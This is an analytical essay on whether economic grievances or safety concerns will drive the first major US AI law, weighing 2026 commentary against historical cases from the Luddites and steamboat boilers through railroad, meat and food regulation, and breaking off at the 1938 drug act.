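# Will Economic Grievances or Safety Concerns Drive the First Major AI Regulation?

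## What the question asks and how to judge it

AI regulation is the law that governs how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Most of it is very recent. The European Union adopted the AI Act, the first comprehensive AI statute, in 2024, and California enacted SB 53, a safety law for developers of the most powerful models, in 2025. Federal policy in the United States has been less steady. In 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, advocated licensing for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The federal government later began opposing states that tried to regulate those models. By December 2026 Congress had not passed a statute aimed mainly at AI.

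There are two competing expectations about what will drive the first major AI law. One is that the law will respond to economic grievances: electricity bills that rise where companies build data centers (the warehouses of computers on which AI runs), jobs lost to automation, and wealth concentrated in a few firms. Conflict over who pays and who gains is called distributional politics. The other expectation is that the law will be safety regulation, meaning rules to prevent physical, security or catastrophic harm from a product or technology. In AI, such rules usually apply to frontier models, the most capable of their time. Many are capability rules, which apply only to models above some threshold of power, often measured by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model.

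### Why some expect economics to decide it

In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 essay for Free Systems, the Stanford political scientist Andy Hall estimates how much economic damage would produce a backlash against AI. Hall separates anxiety, which shows up in polls, from backlash, which requires concrete demands for punitive policies. Americans were anxious about AI, but it was not among the twenty issues they ranked highest, and no more than 1 percent named it in an open-ended Fox News poll question. Hall expects real backlash once unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public has a clear story that AI is to blame. Hall calls the two-point figure a guess, but bases it on recent estimates that link each extra point of unemployment to a loss of about one point in the governing party's vote. A two-point loss would have changed the result in 2024. Hall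 also draws on the history of the New Deal, which Roosevelt's advisers designed while Huey Long and the sit-down strikes threatened something more radical, and concludes that American politics reacts to economic damage and seldom prepares for it.

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks much less would be enough. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis*, Leicht called even a one-point rise politically unsustainable, because so many politicians would gain from magnifying it. A single episode in which 20,000 people lose their jobs would be enough, especially if they were young graduates, because voters outside the affected industry have children who hope for the same careers. Leicht doubts that safety concerns can compete, because cyberattacks still feel abstract and most accidents that would frighten the public are so terrible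 that a law should be passed before they happen.

The economic argument draws on an older idea, that people judge a technology by what it does to their incomes. The journalist Jasmine Sun, in *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), quotes the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey, who holds this view and concludes that workers resist machines that replace them and welcome machines that help them. Some evidence on turnout fits. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the largest protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, with one small town's petition against a planned data center in Pennsylvania. About 300 people came to the protest, in London in February 2026, while the petition drew more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is rough, since signing takes less effort than marching and a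 town can stop a building. But the second difference is part of the economic argument, because people fight where they can win.

### Why others expect safety to decide it

The morning after the November 2026 midterm elections, Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI policy newsletter Transformer, published *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026). Hashim expects Congress in the first few months of 2027 to pass a bill with tough safety standards, mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. The main reason is that Democrats won large majorities and might hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed to end debate. Hashim also argues that members now have less to fear from campaign groups with AI-industry money, because those groups did badly. President Trump would still have to sign the bill, and Hashim does not claim to know whether he would.

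Officials had become alarmed earlier. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, and Trump administration officials who had dismissed security risks for months began to speak differently. Until September, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), much of the public anger had centred on tangible concerns such as lost jobs and power bills. Then an Anthropic researcher resigned, accusing the leading labs of gambling with people's lives, and within two days legislators from both parties were calling for rules. But at the end of that month, the only step Congress could plausibly take before the elections was a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development*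 (2026).

Much of the disagreement between Leicht and Hashim comes down to salience, the weight voters give an issue when they vote, as distinct from what they think about it. Leicht treats public attention as what drives legislation, and safety has trouble getting it. Hashim writes that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but he expects a strong law anyway. Trippenbach and colleagues (2025) give him some support in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, where they note that when few voters care about an issue, elites and institutions settle it. They concluded that without mass mobilisation the industry's lobby would get its way, but the same mechanism would produce Hashim's safety law if the elites changed their minds.

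Some observers don't choose between the two. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations expects job losses and dangerous misuse to put pressure on Washington together. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, he adds that the longer Congress waits, the more likely it is to pass a hasty law in response to a crisis. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) describes a cycle that earlier technologies went through, in which promoters praise a new product, harms accumulate, the public demands action, and rules follow. The account is plausible for cars and television, but it leaves open which kind of harm would lead to AI regulation, which is the question here.

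### What "first", "major" and "drive" mean

Which major AI regulation counts as first depends on the place. Worldwide, it is the EU's AI Act, and among the American states SB 53 is the natural candidate. Only a federal statute remains open to forecast. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that three serious bills on frontier models were before Congress on December 4, 2026, and that none had passed.

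Congress has already legislated on AI in small ways, so the question depends on what counts as "major." The only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, whether real or AI-made. The defense authorization act for 2026 also has provisions on how the military and the intelligence agencies use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Neither is mainly about AI. A reasonable definition of a major AI law is a federal statute that is mainly about AI or its data centers and puts binding duties on the companies behind them.

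The hard case is the Ratepayer Protection Act (a ratepayer is a household or firm that pays for electricity from a utility). The House passed it 417–3 in September 2026, according to Hale (2026) in *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*. But as Saunders (2026) points out in *AIPolitics 29*, the bill only requires state regulators and some utilities to *consider* making large data centers pay for the equipment built to serve them, and they may decline if they give reasons by a deadline. Such a bill could become the first federal statute about AI's costs without being a major one, so anyone betting on the question should decide beforehand whether it counts.

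"Drive" is the hardest of the three words to apply, because a law has more than one cause. For any statute, it helps to consider the opening cause, the passing event and the content separately. The opening cause is the grievance that first put the issue before lawmakers. The passing event is whatever turned a stalled proposal into law. The content is what the enacted text requires or forbids. These often give different answers about whether economic grievances or safety concerns drove the law.

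In an invented example, electricity bills jump in three Midwestern states after a wave of data-center building. This is a price shock, a sudden and widely felt change in the price of something people must buy or sell. A senator writes a bill, the Fair Grid Act, to make data centers pay for their own power lines. It sits in committee for a year. Then criminals use an AI system to shut down a chain of hospitals. Party leaders want to pass something on AI before the recess, and the Fair Grid Act is ready. They bring it to the floor with two new pages that require AI developers to report serious incidents to the government.

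Economic concerns put this law on the agenda, a safety failure got it passed, and its content is mostly about power lines. A historian of electricity pricing would classify it as distributional politics, while a reporter in the Senate gallery that week would have called it a response to what happened at the hospitals. Each would be partly right. The claim that one force drove a law is strong only when that force explains how the law got on the agenda, why it passed, and what it contains. Otherwise, it is better to say which of the three one means.

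### What can happen to the safety rules

In the story as told, the safety rules are *attached*, meaning they become law as part of a statute whose main purpose is economic. Small changes to the plot would lead to three other endings.

Suppose that after the hospital attack the leaders had replaced the bill's power provisions with a testing regime for frontier models. The bill would then have been *converted*, meaning that an economic proposal became a safety law before it passed, and the angry ratepayers who started it would have gotten nothing. Suppose instead that there was no attack and the Fair Grid Act passed on rates alone, but created an office in the Commerce Department to oversee data centers. If, three years later, that office and its Senate allies won the power to test models, the safety rules would have *followed*. Safety rules count as having followed only if the economic law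 created the agency or coalition that got them passed, not merely if they came later.

In the last outcome, the one safety advocates fear, the Fair Grid Act passes on rates alone, leaders announce that Congress has dealt with AI, and a separate testing bill loses its place on the calendar and dies. The economic measure has then *crowded out* the safety rules by taking the time, votes or bargaining room they needed. This is the hardest of the four outcomes to establish, because most bills die anyway and the claim depends on what would have happened to the testing bill without its rival. The evidence would have to be fairly specific, such as a leader trading one bill for the other, or supporters abandoning the testing bill once they had something to show their voters.

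### Why grievances do not turn into laws by themselves

Millions of people can share a complaint for years without getting a political response. Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026) quotes a post in which Hall says Americans have disliked social media for a decade without any meaningful political action.

The economist George Stigler gave the standard explanation in 1971. If a rule costs each of 100 million households five dollars a year and gives the resulting $500 million to ten firms, no household will spend an afternoon fighting it, but each firm will gladly pay lobbyists, lawyers and campaigns to gain its $50 million. Because the small organised group outspends the large unorganised one, Stigler argued, industries tend to acquire the regulation that governs them and shape it for their own benefit.

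Taken literally, this would mean that consumers never win, which is false. In 1976 Sam Peltzman repaired the theory by giving the politician two things to worry about. Let $p$ be the price that the regulator allows and $\pi = f(p)$ the industry's profit at that price. Political support $M(p, \pi)$ falls when prices rise and grows when profits do. The politician who wants the most support sets the price where

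$$-M_p = M_\pi f'(p),$$

that is, where the support lost to angry consumers by one more step in price just equals the support gained from a grateful industry. Because consumers do cost votes, the left side is positive, so profit must still be rising with price at that point. The regulated price therefore sits below what a monopolist would choose: the industry gets a good deal but not everything. A price shock that makes voters angrier pushes the balance toward them.

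The Ratepayer Protection Act looks a good deal like Peltzman's compromise. Households got a hearing with a deadline, and companies avoided a national mandate. *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act* (Davidson, 2026) reported that the data-center industry objected to late changes in the text, but the House passed the bill overwhelmingly. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners, cited in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026), thought it would largely reinforce a shift in state rules that was already under way.

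Stigler's account needs another correction for AI, because the industry is divided over regulation and cannot simply buy the rules it wants. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts $27.9 million in midterm spending by super PACs (campaign groups that may raise unlimited sums) that favour light regulation, and $44.4 million by groups that want stricter rules. Some of the $44.4 million comes from Anthropic's chief executive and researchers.

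Organised groups can also turn a law to their own ends after it passes. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, gives an example in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, which argues against SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. In his example, a state creates an office to police catastrophic risks from frontier models, but few catastrophes occur and the staff have little to do. Meanwhile parents begin to teach their children at home with AI, public schools lose pupils, and the teachers' unions want someone to step in. The office already regulates the models the parents are using and can start to find the models' safety certificates inadequate. Within a few years the safety law is protecting teachers' jobs. The story is hypothetical, and Ball wrote it to oppose such offices. McGuire's warning about hasty laws is a fair reply, since politicians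 who have no regulator to turn to will write new rules in the middle of a scandal.

Stigler and Peltzman explain who wins a contest but say less about when one takes place. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, is the usual guide to timing. Kingdon saw three more or less independent streams in Washington: problems that people worry about, proposals that specialists have drafted, and politics, meaning elections, moods and majorities. A law becomes possible when the three meet, which Kingdon called a policy window. A crisis or an election can open one. Windows close quickly, so legislators who want to act in time use a text that already exists, whether or not it fits the problem that opened the window. This is why the invented senator's bill passed after the hospital attack.

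Saxena (2026) reported on September 17, 2026, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer and none had reached the floor. Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing their leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The measure that did get a House vote that week was the one on power costs, which had cleared committee 52–0. By Saunders' account, the Republican leadership had been noncommittal for two months before scheduling it for the last week before the election. Meanwhile, Speaker Mike Johnson was saying on television that safety was the companies' responsibility. It is hard to tell from the timing alone whether the alarm about extinction helped the electricity bill or merely coincided with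 it.

Leicht and Hashim both expect the next window for legislation in 2027, once the new Congress sits. At least one existing draft mixes safety and economic rules. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft from June 2026, combines provisions on frontier-model safety with a duty to disclose mass layoffs caused by AI, and would preempt (override) state laws on the same subject for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported, so combining provisions that appeal to different groups can also broaden the opposition.

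## Factories, railroads and food, 1811–1914

### Machine breakers and factory children

In March 1811 stocking knitters in the villages around Nottingham began smashing the knitting frames of employers who cut their pay or flooded the market with cheap goods. They signed their threats with the name of Ned Ludd, who probably never existed, and became known as Luddites. The movement spread to Yorkshire, where skilled cloth finishers attacked the shearing machines that did their job, and to Lancashire, where workers attacked power looms. War with Napoleon had closed export markets, and bread was expensive. The workers' complaint was entirely about who gained and who lost from the machines.

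In February 1812 the government introduced a bill to make frame breaking punishable by death. Since 1788 frame breakers had risked transportation to a penal colony for seven to fourteen years. Hansard, the parliamentary record, shows one member complaining that ministers had modelled the bill on an earlier law and raised the penalty to death without giving a reason. At an earlier sitting, another entry shows, a member argued that nobody had proved transportation too mild and that the real difficulty was finding the culprits. Many knitters rented their frames and some helped the breakers, so he wanted to make tenants liable for the frames' value. Byron, the poet, opposed the bill in his first speech in the House of Lords, which is reprinted in History of Information's *Lord Byron Defends the Luddites in his Maiden Speech*. He said that one man on a new type of frame did the work of many and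 produced goods too poor to sell at home. The bill became law in March.

The knitters also sought a law of their own, and in 1812 their leader, Gravener Henson, took a bill to London that would have outlawed the cheap goods and regulated how employers paid workers. The Commons passed a weakened version in July, but the Lords rejected it. Over the next two years Parliament instead repealed the Elizabethan laws on wages and apprenticeship, which craftsmen had been asking magistrates to enforce. In January 1813 a special court at York had seventeen men hanged for murder, riot and robbery. The last large wave of attacks came in 1816.

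The Luddite movement was a full economic backlash. Its workers were organised, made a specific demand for protective rules and had a clear idea of who was to blame. By Andy Hall's reasoning, such a backlash should be enough to move a government through elections, but most Luddites could not vote.

Parliament passed its first effective factory law in 1833 to protect children. Acts of 1802 and 1819 had already limited children's hours in some mills, but they left enforcement to local magistrates, who did little. In 1830 Richard Oastler, a Yorkshire land agent, published a letter that compared the children in Bradford's mills to slaves. A parliamentary committee then heard former child workers describe beatings and fourteen-hour days, and a royal commission followed. The new act banned children under nine from most textile mills and limited those under thirteen to nine hours a day and those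 under eighteen to twelve. It also created four government inspectors, which made it harder for mill owners to ignore than the earlier acts.

Adult workers had marched for a ten-hour limit on children's work partly because it would shorten their own day, since a mill could hardly run without its child helpers. The commissioners understood this and set a nine-hour limit for the youngest children, so that owners could work them in relays and keep the adults at their machines as long as before. The coalition's economic demand, a shorter day for adults, therefore failed, but its campaign to protect children produced a law and an inspectorate. Rules on fencing dangerous machinery came in 1844, after the inspectors had spent years asking for them.

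### Steamboat boilers

The first federal safety law in the United States concerned steamboats, which gave almost nobody an economic grievance. They made travel on the western rivers cheap and fast, but their boiler explosions killed about 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848. That estimate is by the historian Louis Hunter and is quoted in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994).

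Before 1838, Congress took up boiler safety after each notorious disaster and then let the matter drop. When the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbor in 1824, killing 13 people, a House member introduced a bill to look into banning high-pressure boilers, but it died soon after leaving committee. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* blew up near Memphis and killed about 60. The House ordered an inquiry, and the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers burst, which its researchers studied by blowing some up in a quarry. A safety bill failed in 1832, and its opponents, mostly Democrats, argued that the Constitution protected steamboat owners' property. Early in 1838 the Senate passed a bill at the urging of President Van Buren, also a Democrat. In April the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing 151 people and opening what Kingdon calls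 a policy window for a proposal that was already prepared. The House acted within three months.

The U.S. Congress' *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* required steamboat owners to have the hull inspected every year and the boilers every six months. The inspection system was weak. A federal judge appointed inspectors when an owner applied, the owner paid five dollars for each inspection, and inspectors relied on their own opinion to decide whether a boiler was sound. The penalties were much tougher. A captain or engineer whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labor for manslaughter. In a lawsuit over a burst boiler, the explosion itself counted as evidence of negligence until the owner proved otherwise.

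Langlois and his co-authors compared deaths with their estimates of how far people travelled on the western rivers each year, and found that the 1838 law made no measurable difference. In the fourteen years after it passed, explosions killed between 0.04 and 0.16 people per million person-miles, with no clear trend. The deaths came in clusters. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* counts seven explosions that killed more than 700 people in the eight months before Congress legislated again. That toll may be too high, since the rates from Langlois and his co-authors imply about 240 explosion deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852, although their series leaves out the East.

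Stein (1992), in *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*, describes the second law's tougher rules and the elaborate structure that enforced them, headed by nine supervising inspectors. Pilots and engineers on passenger boats now needed licences, and boilers had to pass a pressure test. In *The New Steamboat Law*, a letter in Scientific American, a campaigner for the act boasted that not one passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries in its first seven months. In the econometric data, deaths on the western rivers fell from about 240 in 1852 to about 10 in 1853.

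Langlois and his co-authors nevertheless give the law limited credit. They argue that boilers had been getting safer since the 1820s, and that federal research and its publication may have mattered more than the inspectors. Their argument has some support, because a pump that kept water in the boiler while the boat was docked came into wide use just before 1852. But their own table suggests that the law helped considerably. Deaths averaged roughly 0.10 per million person-miles in the eight years up to 1852 and roughly 0.03 in the eight years after.

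Steamboats were not unusually dangerous for their time. The same study puts their boiler risk in the range of car travel for much of the twentieth century, and judges that stagecoaches and ocean ships were considerably worse. Hunter argues that Congress singled out boilers because large disasters close to home moved the public more than any calculation of risk did. Such disasters both started the push for regulation and led to its passage, and both laws dealt entirely with safety. They fit the safety account better than any other nineteenth-century law.

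### Freight rates and couplers

Unlike most Luddites, the farmers of the American Midwest could vote. Their grievance began with crop prices. Wheat fell from about two dollars a bushel just after the Civil War to about one dollar in the early 1870s. Other prices fell too, but mortgage payments did not, and freight was the cost farmers could most easily blame on someone.

Railroads competed with each other and with canals for traffic between big cities, so long-haul rates fell. On short hauls, a farmer often had only one line to choose from, and it could charge nearly a monopoly price. *Understanding the Rise of Regulation during the Progressive Era* (Law 2024), a survey of research on the period, traces the demand for regulation to this difference. In one famous case, the Wabash railroad charged 15 cents per hundred pounds to carry freight from Peoria, Illinois, to New York and 25 cents from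 Gilman, which was 86 miles nearer. There was no price shock, since the cost of moving goods was falling overall, but farmers objected to paying more than others for shorter hauls.

Farmers organised through the Grange, a fraternal society that had more than 800,000 members by 1875. Between 1871 and 1874 Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin passed the Granger laws, which set maximum charges for railroads or for the elevators that stored grain. The companies sued. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), a case about the fees of Chicago grain elevators, the Supreme Court held that a state could regulate private property that was "affected with a public interest". Nine years later, in the *Wabash* case, the Court ruled that only the federal government could regulate rates on freight that crossed state lines. Most of the freight that farmers cared about crossed state lines, so the states could no longer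 regulate its rates.

The *Wabash* ruling led Congress to pass a railroad law after a decade of debate. John Reagan of Texas had got a bill through the House more than once, and Senator Shelby Cullom of Illinois had a rival version that relied on a commission. President Cleveland signed a compromise, the Interstate Commerce Act, in February 1887, less than four months after the decision. The act required "reasonable and just" rates and made railroads publish them. It banned secret rebates and pools, in which competing lines shared traffic or revenue. It also addressed the complaint of the farmer in Gilman by forbidding railroads to charge more for a shorter haul than for a longer one over the same line in the same direction, when conditions were substantially similar. The act created the Interstate Commerce Commission to enforce these rules.

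Historians have argued ever since about whom the law was meant to help. In the 1960s, the historian Gabriel Kolko claimed that the railroads wanted it because their private agreements to keep prices up kept collapsing and the government could enforce higher prices. Older accounts credit the farmers. A third view, reported by Law, comes from the political economists Thomas Gilligan, William Marshall and Barry Weingast, who studied how the bill passed two chambers with different interests. They concluded that it had to please both sides, with lower short-haul rates for farmers and some help for railroads in holding up long-haul rates. This is close to Peltzman's account of a politician balancing angry customers against a grateful industry. The arrangement didn't last. The commission favored the long-haul railroads at first, then came under the influence of shippers and refused rate increases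 while costs rose, until some railroads went bankrupt.

The 1887 act did not address safety, although railroad work was extremely dangerous. To join two freight cars, a brakeman stood between them as they rolled together, guided an iron link into a socket by hand and dropped a pin through it. To stop the train, brakemen ran along the roofs and turned a wheel on each car. They died one or two at a time in freight yards, without a single disaster like the *Moselle* to draw front-page coverage.

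The new commission could demand annual reports from the railroads, and it used this power to collect casualty figures as well as accounts. In the year to June 1889 it counted 1,972 railroad workers killed and 20,028 injured. That December President Benjamin Harrison asked Congress for a law on brakes and couplers and compared the danger trainmen faced to that of soldiers in wartime. In the year to June 1893 the commission counted 2,727 killed and 31,729 injured. Of these, 433 died and more than 11,000 were hurt while coupling cars.

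Harrison signed the Safety Appliance Act on March 2, 1893. It required couplers that locked on impact, so that nobody had to step between the cars, and train brakes that the engineer could work from the locomotive. Railroads had until 1898 to comply, and the commission extended the deadline to August 1900. By 1902 coupling accidents killed fewer than 200 workers a year and injured fewer than 3,000, although the railroads employed about a third more people than in 1893. But 2,969 railroad workers died in all that year, more than before the act, and the overall death rate had fallen only from about one worker in 320 to one in 400.

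In the terms set out earlier, these safety rules *followed* an economic law. Farmers had demanded the commission to control freight rates, and it went on to produce the evidence for a law on train safety. The trainmen's unions also wanted the law. So did Lorenzo Coffin, an Iowa farmer who had seen a brakeman lose his fingers, had served on his state's railroad commission and had campaigned for safer cars for well over a decade. The railroads' own car builders had settled on a standard type of coupler by 1888, which weakened the objection that no workable design existed. Some safety law would probably have passed without the commission, though perhaps later and with worse figures to support it. Even with the commission, the safety law came six years after the economic one, and the couplers became compulsory seven years after that.

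### Cattle prices and meat inspection

Meat is harder to classify, because the law looks like safety regulation but many of the people who asked for it were worried about money. Until the 1870s, most fresh beef in eastern cities came from cattle brought there alive and killed by local butchers. Then a few Chicago firms, led by Armour, Swift and Morris, began to slaughter cattle on a disassembly line and ship the carcasses in refrigerated rail cars. Newman (2024), in *Playing the Defense*, reports that the new methods cut the time to slaughter and dress a cow from nine hours to thirty-five minutes. Retail meat prices fell by 6 to 8 percent a year between 1883 and 1889, while overall consumer prices fell by 1.4 percent.

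Shoppers gained, but butchers could not match the packers' prices, and ranchers now sold to a handful of large buyers just as cattle prices were falling. Cattle sold for $5.59 per hundred pounds in 1880 and $3.86 in 1890, a fall of 31 percent, according to figures published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. By the same figures, the supply of cattle grew by about half over the decade, which would have pushed prices down whatever the packers did. The ranchers blamed the packers, whom they called the Beef Trust.

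The economist Gary Libecap argued that the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 and the Meat Inspection Act of 1891 were closely linked (*The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection and Antitrust*, 1991; published in *Economic Inquiry* in 1992). In his account, both laws came in part from local slaughterhouses' and farmers' fear of the Chicago packers, and other small businesses that felt threatened by large firms took up the cause.

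The ranchers and butchers had obvious reasons to want an antitrust law, but in Law's summary of the argument, they wanted inspection for opposite reasons. The ranchers expected federal inspectors to show that western cattle were healthy, so that buyers would stop marking them down. The butchers had been telling customers that Chicago beef was unwholesome and expected inspectors to prove it. Both groups could support a safety rule because neither had to say in advance what the inspectors would find.

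The campaign began in the states. In March 1889 delegations from more than a dozen states met in St. Louis and drafted two model laws, according to AIER, a free-market research institute. Within the year, Newman writes, twelve states had adopted antitrust laws and butchers had lobbied twenty legislatures to require that animals be inspected alive before slaughter. Minnesota's inspectors could not see an animal alive if it had been slaughtered in Chicago, so the health rule in effect banned Chicago beef. The Supreme Court struck down Minnesota's version in 1890.

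Foreign governments influenced the 1891 act as much as the butchers did. Between 1879 and 1881, Germany and other European countries banned American pork, citing trichinosis, a disease caused by a worm in undercooked meat. American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million in 1882 and to $59 million by 1889. In Newman's account, the packers at first resisted federal inspection because asking for it would look like admitting that something was wrong with their meat. They later came to value it as a government seal of quality at taxpayers' expense. In 1890 their lobbyist got the Senate's plan changed so that inspectors would work in Chicago instead of at the ports. When Germany refused to accept the resulting law, Congress passed the broader act of March 1891, which required inspection of exports and offered it for meat sold across state lines. Exports recovered to $114 million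 by 1900. The Encyclopedia of Chicago also credits foreign governments with the start of federal pork inspection.

Scholars disagree about whether the meat was actually dangerous. FEE, a free-market foundation, quotes Libecap's conclusion that there was "no evidence of a major health issue" over beef at the time. Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode, economic historians who study animal disease, take a different view of the record as a whole. Their 2004 paper, *The “Tuberculous Cattle Trust”*, examines bovine tuberculosis around 1900, when one dealer exposed thousands of dairy herds and families to the disease, and finds that genuine health concerns led to regulation in that case. Their book *Arresting Contagion* traces modern food safety programs back to the fight against livestock disease. Olmstead and Rhode estimate, in figures Law cites, that the benefits of eliminating Texas fever, a cattle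 disease, were 9 to 20 times the cost. Lamoreaux and Coclanis (2019), in *Roundtable Review*, call the book "unabashedly upbeat" about government regulation, which is a reason to read it with some caution.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Libecap's evidence is about who pushed for the 1891 act, and the export bans and the butchers explain that push better than consumers do, since hardly any consumers were asking for the law. The tuberculosis evidence is about whether inspection did any good, and much of it comes from later years. Even Newman, who thinks the law was a favor to big business, accepts that the packers sold diseased pork and that in the 1890s they secretly sold condemned meat in the United States. A coalition can pass a safety law out of economic self-interest and still be right that there is a safety problem.

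The Sherman Act was less effective as a remedy for the ranchers. Law cites a study by the economist Werner Troesken, who found that the act's passage did not significantly harm the large trusts. They may even have gained, to the extent that a mild federal law displaced tougher state enforcement.

### The 1906 laws

By the time Congress returned to meat, the ranchers' and farmers' grievance had faded. Libecap (1998), in *The Great Depression and the Regulating State*, describes how Congress answered farm unrest in the late nineteenth century with railroad regulation, antitrust law and food inspection, and how the demand for federal help weakened after 1900 as crop prices rose. The years from 1910 to 1914 later became known as the golden age of agriculture. Shoppers, meanwhile, were angry about the high price of meat. President Theodore Roosevelt opened an antitrust investigation of the packers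 before the 1904 election, but it found that they controlled only about half of the nation's beef and led to no new law.

In February 1906 Upton Sinclair, a socialist, published *The Jungle*, a novel he had set out to write about wage slavery. It follows a Lithuanian immigrant family as the packing plants ruin their health, their income and finally their marriage, but readers remembered the small part that described what went into the sausages. Sinclair later said that he had aimed at the public's heart and hit it in the stomach. More than a million people read the book in 1906, by one estimate, and meat sales fell sharply.

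Roosevelt sent Charles Neill and James Reynolds to Chicago to investigate, and they reported rotten wooden tables, bloody aprons and workers spitting on floors where they also put meat. Newman doubts their account because they didn't know the industry and disliked big business. Newman also cites the Agriculture Department, which accused Sinclair of deliberate misrepresentation and reported no sign of poisoned rats in the food. But the department's own inspectors worked in those plants, so they had a reason to find things in order.

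In May the Senate passed a bill by Albert Beveridge of Indiana that required stringent inspection, let the department set sanitary rules and made the packers pay the cost. The packers' allies ran the House Agriculture Committee. Thomas Wilson, who represented the packers at its hearings, told members that the government could send as many inspectors as it liked, "provided we do not have to pay for them". He also asked Congress to put small firms under the same rules, because they were escaping the cost of condemned carcasses. The Meat Inspection Act that Roosevelt signed on June 30 met both demands. It made inspection compulsory for meat in interstate trade, at taxpayers' expense, and let the department set sanitary standards.

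Kolko took this outcome as proof that the packers had wanted regulation to crush smaller rivals. Newman shares Kolko's dislike of the act but corrects him on the sequence. The reformers proposed the bill, the packers feared it, and they praised it only after they had rewritten it. Law answers both that a rule can help large firms even if it wasn't written for them. Large packers could spread the cost of compliance over more meat, but if inspection also let consumers trust what they bought, the public gained as well.

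*The Jungle* is about packing workers' wages, injuries, child labor and debt, but the act it helped to pass had no provision on any of these. This was not conversion in the strict sense, because Congress had no labor bill before it that could have become a food bill. Consumer safety still replaced the workers' economic grievances, but it did so before anyone drafted a bill. Sinclair's account of those grievances reached millions of people who ate meat but did not work in a packing plant, and they demanded protection for themselves.

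The Pure Food and Drugs Act, which Roosevelt signed the same day, had a much longer history. More than a hundred food and drug bills had failed in Congress since 1879. Advances in chemistry had made it easy to bulk out or disguise food in ways buyers could not detect, so honest producers struggled to charge more for the real thing. Many states had already passed labeling laws. In an earlier study, Law found that states were more likely to adopt these laws where traditional food producers and organized consumers were strong, and that price and consumption patterns were consistent with the laws solving a real problem of trust.

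In their 2006 study *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, Law and Libecap tested three explanations for the federal act: consumers wanted to know what they were buying, producers wanted to hurt competitors, or officials and journalists used alarming information to build support. They concluded that all three were needed to explain it. Certain producers wanted to use the law against competitors, reformers wanted reliable food and medicine, and the press and its allies in government determined when it passed. The chief ally was Harvey Wiley, the head of the Agriculture Department's Bureau of Chemistry, who stood to run the new program. Late in 1905 *Collier's* magazine published a series on patent medicines, many of which contained alcohol or opium, and Law credits such reporting in a survey with helping to create effective political support for the act. Law and Libecap also found that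 the groups behind the law did not get what they wanted, because they could control neither the agency that enforced it nor the courts.

Clayton Coppin and Jack High, two historians of the act, reject the idea that consumers needed protecting. They argue that adulterated food caused no health crisis and that the only consumers who campaigned were a small number of middle-class women. Law replies that cheating on ingredients harms buyers even when it doesn't poison them, and that small groups usually lead campaigns on behalf of large ones. Law has the stronger argument on food. The dispute matters less for drugs, because the act did so little about them. It banned false labels and required medicine labels to disclose alcohol, opium, cocaine and a few other ingredients, but a company could still sell a new medicine without testing whether it was safe.

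## Two drug laws and the disasters that passed them, 1933–1962

### The five-year bill and the elixir

The 1906 act remained the main federal drug law for thirty-two years, with only small amendments. In 1933 Rexford Tugwell, the assistant secretary of agriculture, got President Franklin Roosevelt's approval to replace the act. Officials of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then part of the Agriculture Department, wrote a bill with a few outside lawyers. One of those lawyers, Cavers, tells the story in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* and admits to being a biased judge. Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician, introduced the bill in June 1933 and later confessed he had not read all of it.

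The bill dealt with cheating as much as with danger, covering deceptive packages and dishonest advertisements along with harmful drugs. The FDA argued for the bill with an exhibit that a newspaper columnist named the Chamber of Horrors. One item was Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed that its maker sold to diabetics, who would die if they took it in place of insulin. A court had acquitted the maker under the old law.

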